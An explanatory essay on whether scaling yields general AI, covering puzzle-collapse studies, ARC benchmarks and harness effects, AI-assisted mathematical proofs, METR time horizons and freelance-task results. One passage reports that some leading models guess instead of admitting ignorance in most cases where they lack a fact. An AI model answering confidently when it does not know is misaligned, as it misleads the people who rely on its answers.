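These scores are from 2024 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has since proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, so matching school problems to memorised templates seems unlikely to explain what current models can do. A milder form of the weakness remains. On Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published in November 2026, the best models were less accurate when they had to answer every close variant of an easy question correctly.

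### Longer versions of known puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, chose puzzles they could make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks it takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves, 8 disks need 255 and 10 disks need 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks and getting pairs of people across a river.

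The researchers analysed 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and let the models write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were then among the leading reasoning models.

Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy fell to that level at about 7 or 8 disks. As the models approached that point, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method into the prompt, so the models only had to follow it, but the models still failed at about the same size.

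Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the test was at fault. Lawsen, who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, made two main objections:

- The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people when the boat holds three, yet the original study counted these cases as failures.
- Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a list of moves for 15 disks would need about 330,000 tokens, five times the limit. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one with very high accuracy.

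The first objection is right. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger river puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper.

The second explains less than it seems to. An 8-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before they could have run out of space. He suggests that they cut their answers short, and quotes one answer with a note that the list would be shortened. Early stopping can't be the whole explanation either, because many of the answers contained illegal moves near the beginning. With 8 disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40. Lawsen also ran too few trials for firm conclusions, and the program he asked for is a standard textbook exercise that probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

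All-or-nothing scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues blamed for sudden jumps in ability, might also explain the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.7% of the time will complete 255 moves without a mistake in about half its attempts, and 1,023 moves in only about one in twenty. But the results don't fit a constant error rate. A first mistake around move 40 implies that about 1 move in 40 goes wrong. At that rate, fewer than half of the 31-move solutions for 5 disks would be perfect, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet got nearly all of them right. Shojaee and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness in its choice of tokens turned off, and its accuracy still collapsed.

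The result that best survives the criticism is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a 10-disk tower but failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains fewer examples of the river puzzle, at least in its larger sizes. Yet the three-pair version is the medieval riddle of the jealous husbands, with actors and their agents in place of wives and husbands. If the riddle was in the models' training data, they failed to apply its solution to the new characters.

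The study also separates the effects of training method and size better than most. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 have the same underlying network, but R1 has had much more reinforcement learning. R1 did better than V3 on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both scored zero on the hardest ones, so the extra training raised the difficulty at which performance collapsed but didn't prevent the collapse.

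The models in that study are no longer near the frontier. The most relevant newer evidence comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that, after 700 frames of one long game, the model was still recording its exact position, its direction and whether it was carrying anything. This suggests that it tracks long sequences much better than the older models did, although this test differs from writing out hundreds of moves in a single answer.

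### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

A model can learn arithmetic or the Tower of Hanoi from its training data. François Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure intelligence by his own definition, as efficiency in learning new skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he compares how hard it is to generalise to a task with what the system already had to work with. Without its weighting terms, his formula for a system that reaches a given level of skill is roughly

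$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the knowledge the system starts with, including anything its designers built in. Experience is the practice it gets. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new board game equally well, one after 10 practice games and the other after 10 million. By this standard, the first is far more intelligent. ARC Prize similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

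In one of the public puzzles from the first version, ARC-AGI-1, the input is a 3 × 3 grid of coloured and black squares, and the output is a 9 × 9 grid made up of nine 3 × 3 blocks. Wherever the small grid has a coloured square, the matching block of the large grid contains a copy of the whole small grid. The other blocks are black. If only the centre and top-left squares are coloured, for example, the copies appear in the central and top-left blocks. The solver has to work out the rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. Most people can do this without special knowledge, and each puzzle has a different rule.

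ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces them with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must work out by trial and error what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The score depends on how many games the player completes and how many actions it takes compared with the number people needed.

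The table gives some scores for late 2026 from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

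A year earlier, the best ordinary commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. So leading models have almost closed the gap on static puzzles, but some cheaper models that do well on those puzzles can hardly play the games. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, nearly matches Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the first two versions but scores 70 points lower on the third. Skill at the older puzzles evidently does not guarantee skill at learning a game. Familiarity with the older format may explain part of the difference. Model size may matter too, but companies rarely publish it, and these models also differ in training.

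### How the software changed the scores

Scores on the games rose very quickly. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connected it to the games.

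ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness uses features of OpenAI's own system to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and summarise the record when it gets too long. OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the harness deleted the model's reasoning after each action, so that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every turn, and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

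The low scores of early 2026 therefore underestimated what the models could do, since the models lost their reasoning after each move. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a common set-up makes comparisons fair, and it now publishes results from both the standard set-up and OpenAI's. Many news stories confused the two, comparing Astra's 99.9% on OpenAI's set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a huge improvement in two months, and the difference in set-up cannot explain it.

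Outside software can help even more. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Tycho that scored 100% on the public games in July, more than a month before Astra. Tycho can have a second component write a program that simulates the game. It tests the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. The model had scored 30.2% without that harness, and its parameters were the same in both results, so the gain came entirely from the software. This makes it harder to say what the test measures, since the people who designed the harness may have done part of the problem-solving.

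### Costs and comparisons with people

High scores on these tests used to require a lot of computation, so ARC Prize also reports costs.

| Test | Solver | Date | Score | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | Late 2025 | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 | Late 2025 | 52.9% | $1.90 per puzzle |
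| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with extra software | Late 2025 | 54% | $30 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% | about $475 per game |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's features | September 2026 | 99.9% | about $340 per game |

The GPT-5.2 figures come from the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, which compares them with an average human score of 60%, but it is unclear which puzzles that average covers. People received $5 per puzzle plus an attendance fee. The costs per game assume 55 unpublished games, the number given in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. People earned about $13 per attempt at those games plus $5 for each game they finished, so Astra cost roughly 20 times as much as a person when it used OpenAI's features, and more than that with the standard harness.

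With OpenAI's features, Astra nevertheless used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figures come from ARC Prize's tests of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score near 100% is well above typical human performance.

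By Chollet's definition, though, efficiency depends on all of a system's experience, including its training as well as its actions in a game. Astra's training was vastly longer than anything a human player has gone through. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on similar games, which would make the private ones less new to it. The result shows that a trained model can learn an unfamiliar game in few moves, but not that the whole process, including training, is efficient.

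ARC Prize accepts that Astra made real progress in generalisation but does not call it AGI. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite goal. Much real work has none of these properties. R&D World contrasts the games with an experiment in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 to do their own research. The agents ran experiments and produced papers, but kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and the papers received some strong rejections from reviewers.

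### Small networks that do well

Some of the most interesting ARC results come from tiny models. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It improves a draft answer up to 16 times instead of producing it in one pass. CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It starts from random parameter values for each puzzle, trains only on that puzzle for about 20 minutes, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Training minimizes the length of a description that accounts for the examples, on the principle that a short rule is more likely to be the true one. Both papers won ARC Prize awards in 2025.

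*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small transformer that trains from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The evaluation has 400 puzzles, so the cost is less than a fifth of a cent per puzzle. Progress has been even faster in ARC Prize's annual contest, whose winning programs can run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. The winner of a separate contest for ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%.

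These results are evidence against the idea that finding a new rule always takes an enormous model. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, because most of the programs can only solve ARC puzzles, and people chose the methods to suit that format. A large language model that scores 95% can also write an essay or fix code. The contest results show how well specialized methods can work on a known type of problem, while the strong scaling claim is about a single system that can handle types of problems nobody prepared it for.

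### Does practice on mathematics and code carry over?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards would be much more valuable if the reasoning it develops on mathematics and code also worked elsewhere.

One group of experiments gives reason to doubt that this training develops new reasoning. Yue and colleagues (2025), whose work Shojaee and colleagues summarise, let models with and without the training make many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. The models without it caught up when given enough attempts. A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. On this evidence, the training mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find. That is useful, since someone who doesn't know the answer can't pick out a correct attempt from 100, but it gives less reason to expect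 new abilities in other subjects.

Shojaee and colleagues found the same on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, when both kinds of model could write the same number of tokens. On AIME, the reasoning models kept an advantage, which was larger on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 problems. The newer problems may have demanded better reasoning, or fewer of them may have leaked into the training data.

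Their puzzles test transfer more directly, because they are neither standard mathematics problems nor programming tasks. On easy puzzles, the reasoning versions did no better than the ordinary ones, and sometimes did worse because they found the right answer early and then went on to explore wrong ones. They did clearly better on puzzles of medium difficulty, even with the same number of tokens. Neither kind solved the hard puzzles. This is some evidence that reasoning skill carries over to unfamiliar problems, but only within limits.

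Only the DeepSeek pair compares models that were trained differently, which weakens the comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is one model with a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off, so its two results come from the same training and differ in how much it writes before answering. DeepSeek also trained R1 on more than mathematics and code.

At the end of 2025, ARC Prize concluded that reasoning models were reliable only where they already had enough knowledge of the subject and could get a clear signal of success. It found the need for prior knowledge strange, because people can reason about things they know little about. Astra's results in the games weaken the case for that condition, since the rules of each game were new to the model. The second condition still holds in the games, because a player can see when a level is complete.

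In *Epicycles All The Way Down*, an essay on Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan gives a reason to expect limited transfer. Krishnan trained small transformers on simple grid patterns and combinations of waves, and they fitted the examples without finding the underlying rules, much as the orbit models had failed to find Newton's law. Written reasoning helps, but a model also learns how to reason from examples, so it can fit those examples without finding the rules behind them. Krishnan expects machines that can do every existing job but can't adapt to new jobs that people invent. The games are evidence against a strict version of this view, because Astra wrote compact rules in its notes for how objects moved and interacted, and used them to plan several steps ahead.

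But Astra did not improve at everything. The Next Web reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra did better than its predecessor on long projects that require knowledge and made up facts much less often. The firm also found that Astra did worse on a set of economically important tasks, customer support for a bank, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. A general improvement in reasoning should have helped with at least some of these.

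To measure transfer properly, a developer would have to train some copies of one pretrained model with reinforcement learning only on mathematics, then test all the copies on tasks unrelated to mathematics. Comparing Astra with earlier models can't replace that experiment, because OpenAI changed many things at once and has not said which mattered.

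## How broad are the abilities of the models of 2026?

Outsiders can't run that experiment, but they can see how many kinds of work the same models do well. By November 2026 the best models had helped prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. They could also finish about half of the technical tasks that take a skilled person more than three working days, and complete two in five freelance projects to a professional standard. But they still misread simple pictures, and one of the strongest models guessed more than half the time when it lacked a fact.

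### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The worst weakness of ordinary tests is that models may have memorised the solutions, which is impossible with unsolved problems. Epoch AI built a test from 68 problems that were all still unsolved in August 2026. The models can use algebra software and an offline collection of papers, but not the internet.

AI began to solve well-known open problems in 2026. In February OpenAI's models attempted ten research problems, and OpenAI believes at least five of the answers are probably correct. In May one of its internal models disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. In August the company published results on ten more problems, in fields from group theory to quantum complexity.

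The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function. For s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood cases, the function equals zero only at numbers whose real part is ½. If true, this limits how irregularly the primes are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for counting them is off by at most about 1.1 million.

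On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had made with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the next day after four checks:

1. The statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts had vetted it there.
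2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. Every step is valid. Several checkers accepted the proof, and two of them come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Few people had expected this so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems. A panel of forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another of those problems by the end of the year.

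People cannot yet learn much from the proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them, and put this one last. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Claude and Alpöge have so far found a proof but not explained it, which takes a different skill.

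### How much came from search or human guidance

Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. He steered the work towards a setting that resembled a simpler case he understood, and Claude then supplied much of the rest, including mathematics in which he is not an expert. In August a colleague had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Alpöge's expertise and a better model may each explain part of the difference between August and November.

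OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, another Millennium Prize problem, relied more on search. The equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company got there:

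- Staff gave several Millennium Prize problems to groups of AI agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove the Navier–Stokes conjecture and others to disprove it.
- Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours.
- Staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
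- Staff used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had received this help.
- Partway through, staff switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

The winning group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. The whole effort used 300 billion tokens, which the programmer Simon Willison priced at $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. A better model, a huge search and human choices all contributed, but the account doesn't show how much each one did.

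The ten August results are better evidence of what a model can do without a large search. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at about $2,000. At an average of $200 per problem, the model cannot have tried everything, so it must have selected promising approaches. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Alpöge got the public model Claude Fable to reproduce about half the results within 24 hours, without help or internet access. It also notes that OpenAI has not said how many other major problems it tried and failed to solve. The success rate can't be calculated without that number.

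Some of these problems may also have been easier than people thought. Scientific American describes one AI proof that followed and combined methods people had already tried. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests that experts spend less time on a problem once it is known to be hard, so they can miss an easy solution. This explanation doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis well, because mathematicians worked on it for more than 160 years and the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

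Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve relies even more clearly on search. A language model writes many candidate programs, a scoring program keeps the best, and the model then varies those. When mathematicians tried it on 67 problems, it slightly improved on the best known answer in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

The results cover much of mathematics, so they are strong evidence of breadth within one subject. They are weaker evidence about scaling, because the models differ from earlier ones in training method as well as size. The results also all come from a subject where a computer can check the answer. Williams suggests that such models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

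### Time horizons on technical tasks

METR measures how long a task a model can complete, using the time the task takes a skilled person. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation. Researchers first record how long people need for each task. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance reaches a chosen level, usually 50%. A typical curve has the form

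$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls with length. Suppose h is 27 hours and b is 1. The model then completes 50% of 27-hour tasks, 67% of tasks half that long and 80% of tasks a quarter as long. Its horizon at 80% reliability is therefore under 7 hours. None of these figures is the time the model itself works, which may be much shorter.

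In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the best public models now have a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with a little over six months from 2019 to 2025.

Horizons this long are hard to measure. When METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the test had few very long tasks and that researchers had often guessed how long people would need for those. METR has since added harder tasks. In January Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too low. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to her January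 forecast, though the change in tasks makes the two numbers less comparable.

The 27-hour figure also applies only to tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The models did much worse when METR tried some tasks that need judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these failures may not last.

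Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is very different. Naam compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from each model's score on a general index. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than the one in Google's. The comparison counts mainly against extrapolating the chart, because METR did not measure the longer horizons. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as three days of an employee's ordinary work, with its vague instructions and changing goals.

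### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in areas such as architecture, product design, data analysis and video animation. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

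The best agent of October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, the increase from 2.5% to 41.3% is an increase from 6 successes to about 99.

This is probably the best evidence that models are improving at more than mathematics and code. No program can check whether an animation is good enough for a client, and the projects vary far more than METR's tasks. But Claude Fable 5.2 still fails on most of them, and every project is digital work with a written brief. The index doesn't cover work that depends on talking to someone over weeks, which includes most teaching. It also can't show how much of the gain came from larger models.

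### Easy questions, guesses and a robot

Kelly and colleagues at Google took the opposite approach in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, the average fell to 86%.

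The drop suggests that the models can answer many of the questions they miss. If a model that is right 97% of the time always missed the same few questions, its consistency score would stay near 97%. If its mistakes fell at random, it would get five answers in a row right only 86% of the time. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure the best a model can do and hide its worst, which matters more to anyone who must rely on it.

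Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. This suggests that more inference compute doesn't improve everything a model does. If a model miscounts the objects in a picture, another 10,000 tokens of reasoning may still be based on the wrong number.

Models also differ in how often they admit that they don't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks factual questions and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, one that guesses on 59% of the other 40 gives about 24 wrong answers, while one that guesses on 4% gives one or two.

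| Model | Effort setting | Guesses when it does not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 4% |

The firm ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models for overall intelligence in the same month, so more capable models are not necessarily more cautious. Training probably affects caution more than size does. If a developer rewards correct answers but gives no credit for "I don't know", the model learns to guess, much as students do when an exam has no negative marking.

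Artificial Analysis also gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes spread over ten tasks. Even this partial success is evidence of breadth. But a robot that fails about four times in ten would be no use in a kitchen, and a simulation leaves out many of the ways real objects slip, bend and break.

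### Do different abilities improve together?

Although these results are uneven, models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, much as Spearman found with children in 1904.

To measure this, researchers put every test on a common scale, so that each has the same average and spread. They then look for the one weighted combination of tests that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. Statisticians call it the first principal component. Here are four imaginary models:

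| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 12% |
| C | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| D | 90% | 80% | 22% |

The correlation is 0.92 between mathematics and coding, 0.92 between mathematics and pictures, and 0.71 between coding and pictures. A single component accounts for about 90% of the variation, so a researcher who knew only a model's overall rank could guess its scores quite well. This strong general factor means that models which are better at one thing are usually better at others, but they aren't necessarily good at everything, and even model D is poor at pictures.

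*Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) did this with real scores from about 100 public models. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Within a family of models built in the same way, scores on that component also rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. This is some of the most direct evidence that scaling improves many abilities at once. However, most of these models were small by current standards, and they predate large-scale reinforcement learning.

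An obvious objection is that developers train for many tests at once. Even if practice in mathematics never helped with coding, or vice versa, a company with ten times the budget could pay for ten times as much practice in both. Its scores would rise together, and a statistician would find a general factor that reflected only differences in budget.

The correlations alone cannot rule this out. Separating the two explanations requires cases where developers try to improve one ability but not another. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted and where answers are easy to check. The one measure without a clear acceleration was WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Models take it without external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. This fits the objection, but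 the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest speed-up would be hard to detect.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Pretraining on more varied text improves a model at almost everything, which would produce a real common factor. Later training on chosen skills improves some abilities more than others.

### A scored definition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a way to score breadth directly. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score gives 10 points to each of ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, memory, vision, hearing and speed.

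GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead, because a system that scored 90% but couldn't form memories would be like a person with amnesia, unable to recall a conversation the next day.

"A Definition of AGI" also distinguishes an ability from a workaround. It does not count searching a file of old notes, or keeping a very long conversation in a model's input, as long-term memory. The 57% score is for GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, so it does not describe the models of late 2026. Leading models now get nearly full marks on the ARC puzzles, so a new assessment would probably give them more points for reasoning. But many of the past year's memory gains have come from software that manages a model's notes, which the definition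 deliberately excludes.

Weighting the abilities equally is a choice, and it makes the score more sensitive to gaps than most test scores are. Further improvement in mathematics would add nothing to GPT-5's total. This is a fair way to test the strong scaling claim, since general intelligence requires the missing abilities as well as improvement in the existing ones.

### Mitchell on jagged intelligence

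Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks this unevenness is fundamental. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she argues that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, but that this isn't true of AI. She also points out that tests written for people, such as the bar exam, assume that no candidate has memorised thousands of books.

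Mitchell adds that a model can be right for the wrong reason. A network trained to recognise skin cancer was highly accurate, but it was more likely to call a mark malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had more often measured the malignant ones. A test that only counts right answers would not reveal this problem. Psychologists who study babies and animals design control experiments to detect problems like it.

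The general factor and Mitchell's finding can both be true, because the factor comes from comparing models with one another, while Mitchell compares one model's performance on different tasks. In the imaginary table, model D beats the other three at everything and is still far better at mathematics than at pictures. Someone deciding whether to use a particular model needs to know how its performance differs between tasks.

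Her claim that benchmark scores rarely predict real-world ability is harder to defend as stated, because the models that do well on ordinary tests have improved very quickly on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real projects.

Mitchell attributes the unevenness to what language models lack, including bodies, curiosity and a stake in what happens. A simpler explanation is that developers have trained models hardest on tasks where a computer can check the answers. If so, a weakness should shrink once developers work on it, as happened with ARC's games, whereas Mitchell's explanation implies that new failures will keep appearing elsewhere. The evidence so far fits both explanations, because old gaps have closed quickly and people keep finding new ones.

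### Mukunda on feedback

Gautam Mukunda (2026) accepts that AI has transformed mathematics, coding and weather forecasting, but thinks these subjects are special because they have plentiful data, fast feedback and clear right answers. In his September 2026 Bloomberg column, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, he compares Samuel Langley, whose aeroplane fell into the Potomac despite $50,000 of government money and a powerful engine, with the Wright brothers, who tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. On this view, intelligence is most valuable where real-world feedback corrects it quickly.

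He concludes that its power probably won't keep growing, because people apply it first where feedback is best, which leaves the harder problems for later. He cites a finding that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also notes that scientists were only part of the atomic bomb project. Los Alamos accounted for 4% of its cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%.

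The Riemann proof appeared two months later and fits Mukunda's argument, since Lean gives fast, clear feedback. The freelance results fit it less well. He lists writing among the tasks that fail his conditions, yet agents have improved greatly at design and animation, where feedback is also slow and a matter of taste. His chip example is mixed evidence too. Progress needed far more researchers, but companies found them and density kept doubling, and AI could supply more research labour than people ever did. Mukunda cites a model by the research group Forethought that includes diminishing returns and still gives roughly 60% odds that fully automated AI research would fit three years of progress into one.

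His argument is also about what intelligence can achieve, which is a separate question from whether scaling produces it. A machine could match people at every cognitive task and still have to wait for an experiment to finish. Suppose a new cancer drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would save only two of the ten years. If it also chose better drugs, so that a company needed one eight-year round of trials instead of three, it would save another sixteen years.

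## Why do models need more experience than people, and can scaling make up for it?

Waiting for experiments slows a machine more if it needs more of them than a person would. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to acquire a skill, and it is the core of François Chollet's definition of intelligence. The strong scaling claim doesn't require models to match people's sample efficiency, but if they don't, developers have to supply enough examples of everything a general intelligence should be able to do.

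### Learning to drive

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its writer had to log 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence in Florida. Waymo's robotaxi AI has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's AI has driven about 130,000 times as far as the learner on real roads alone.

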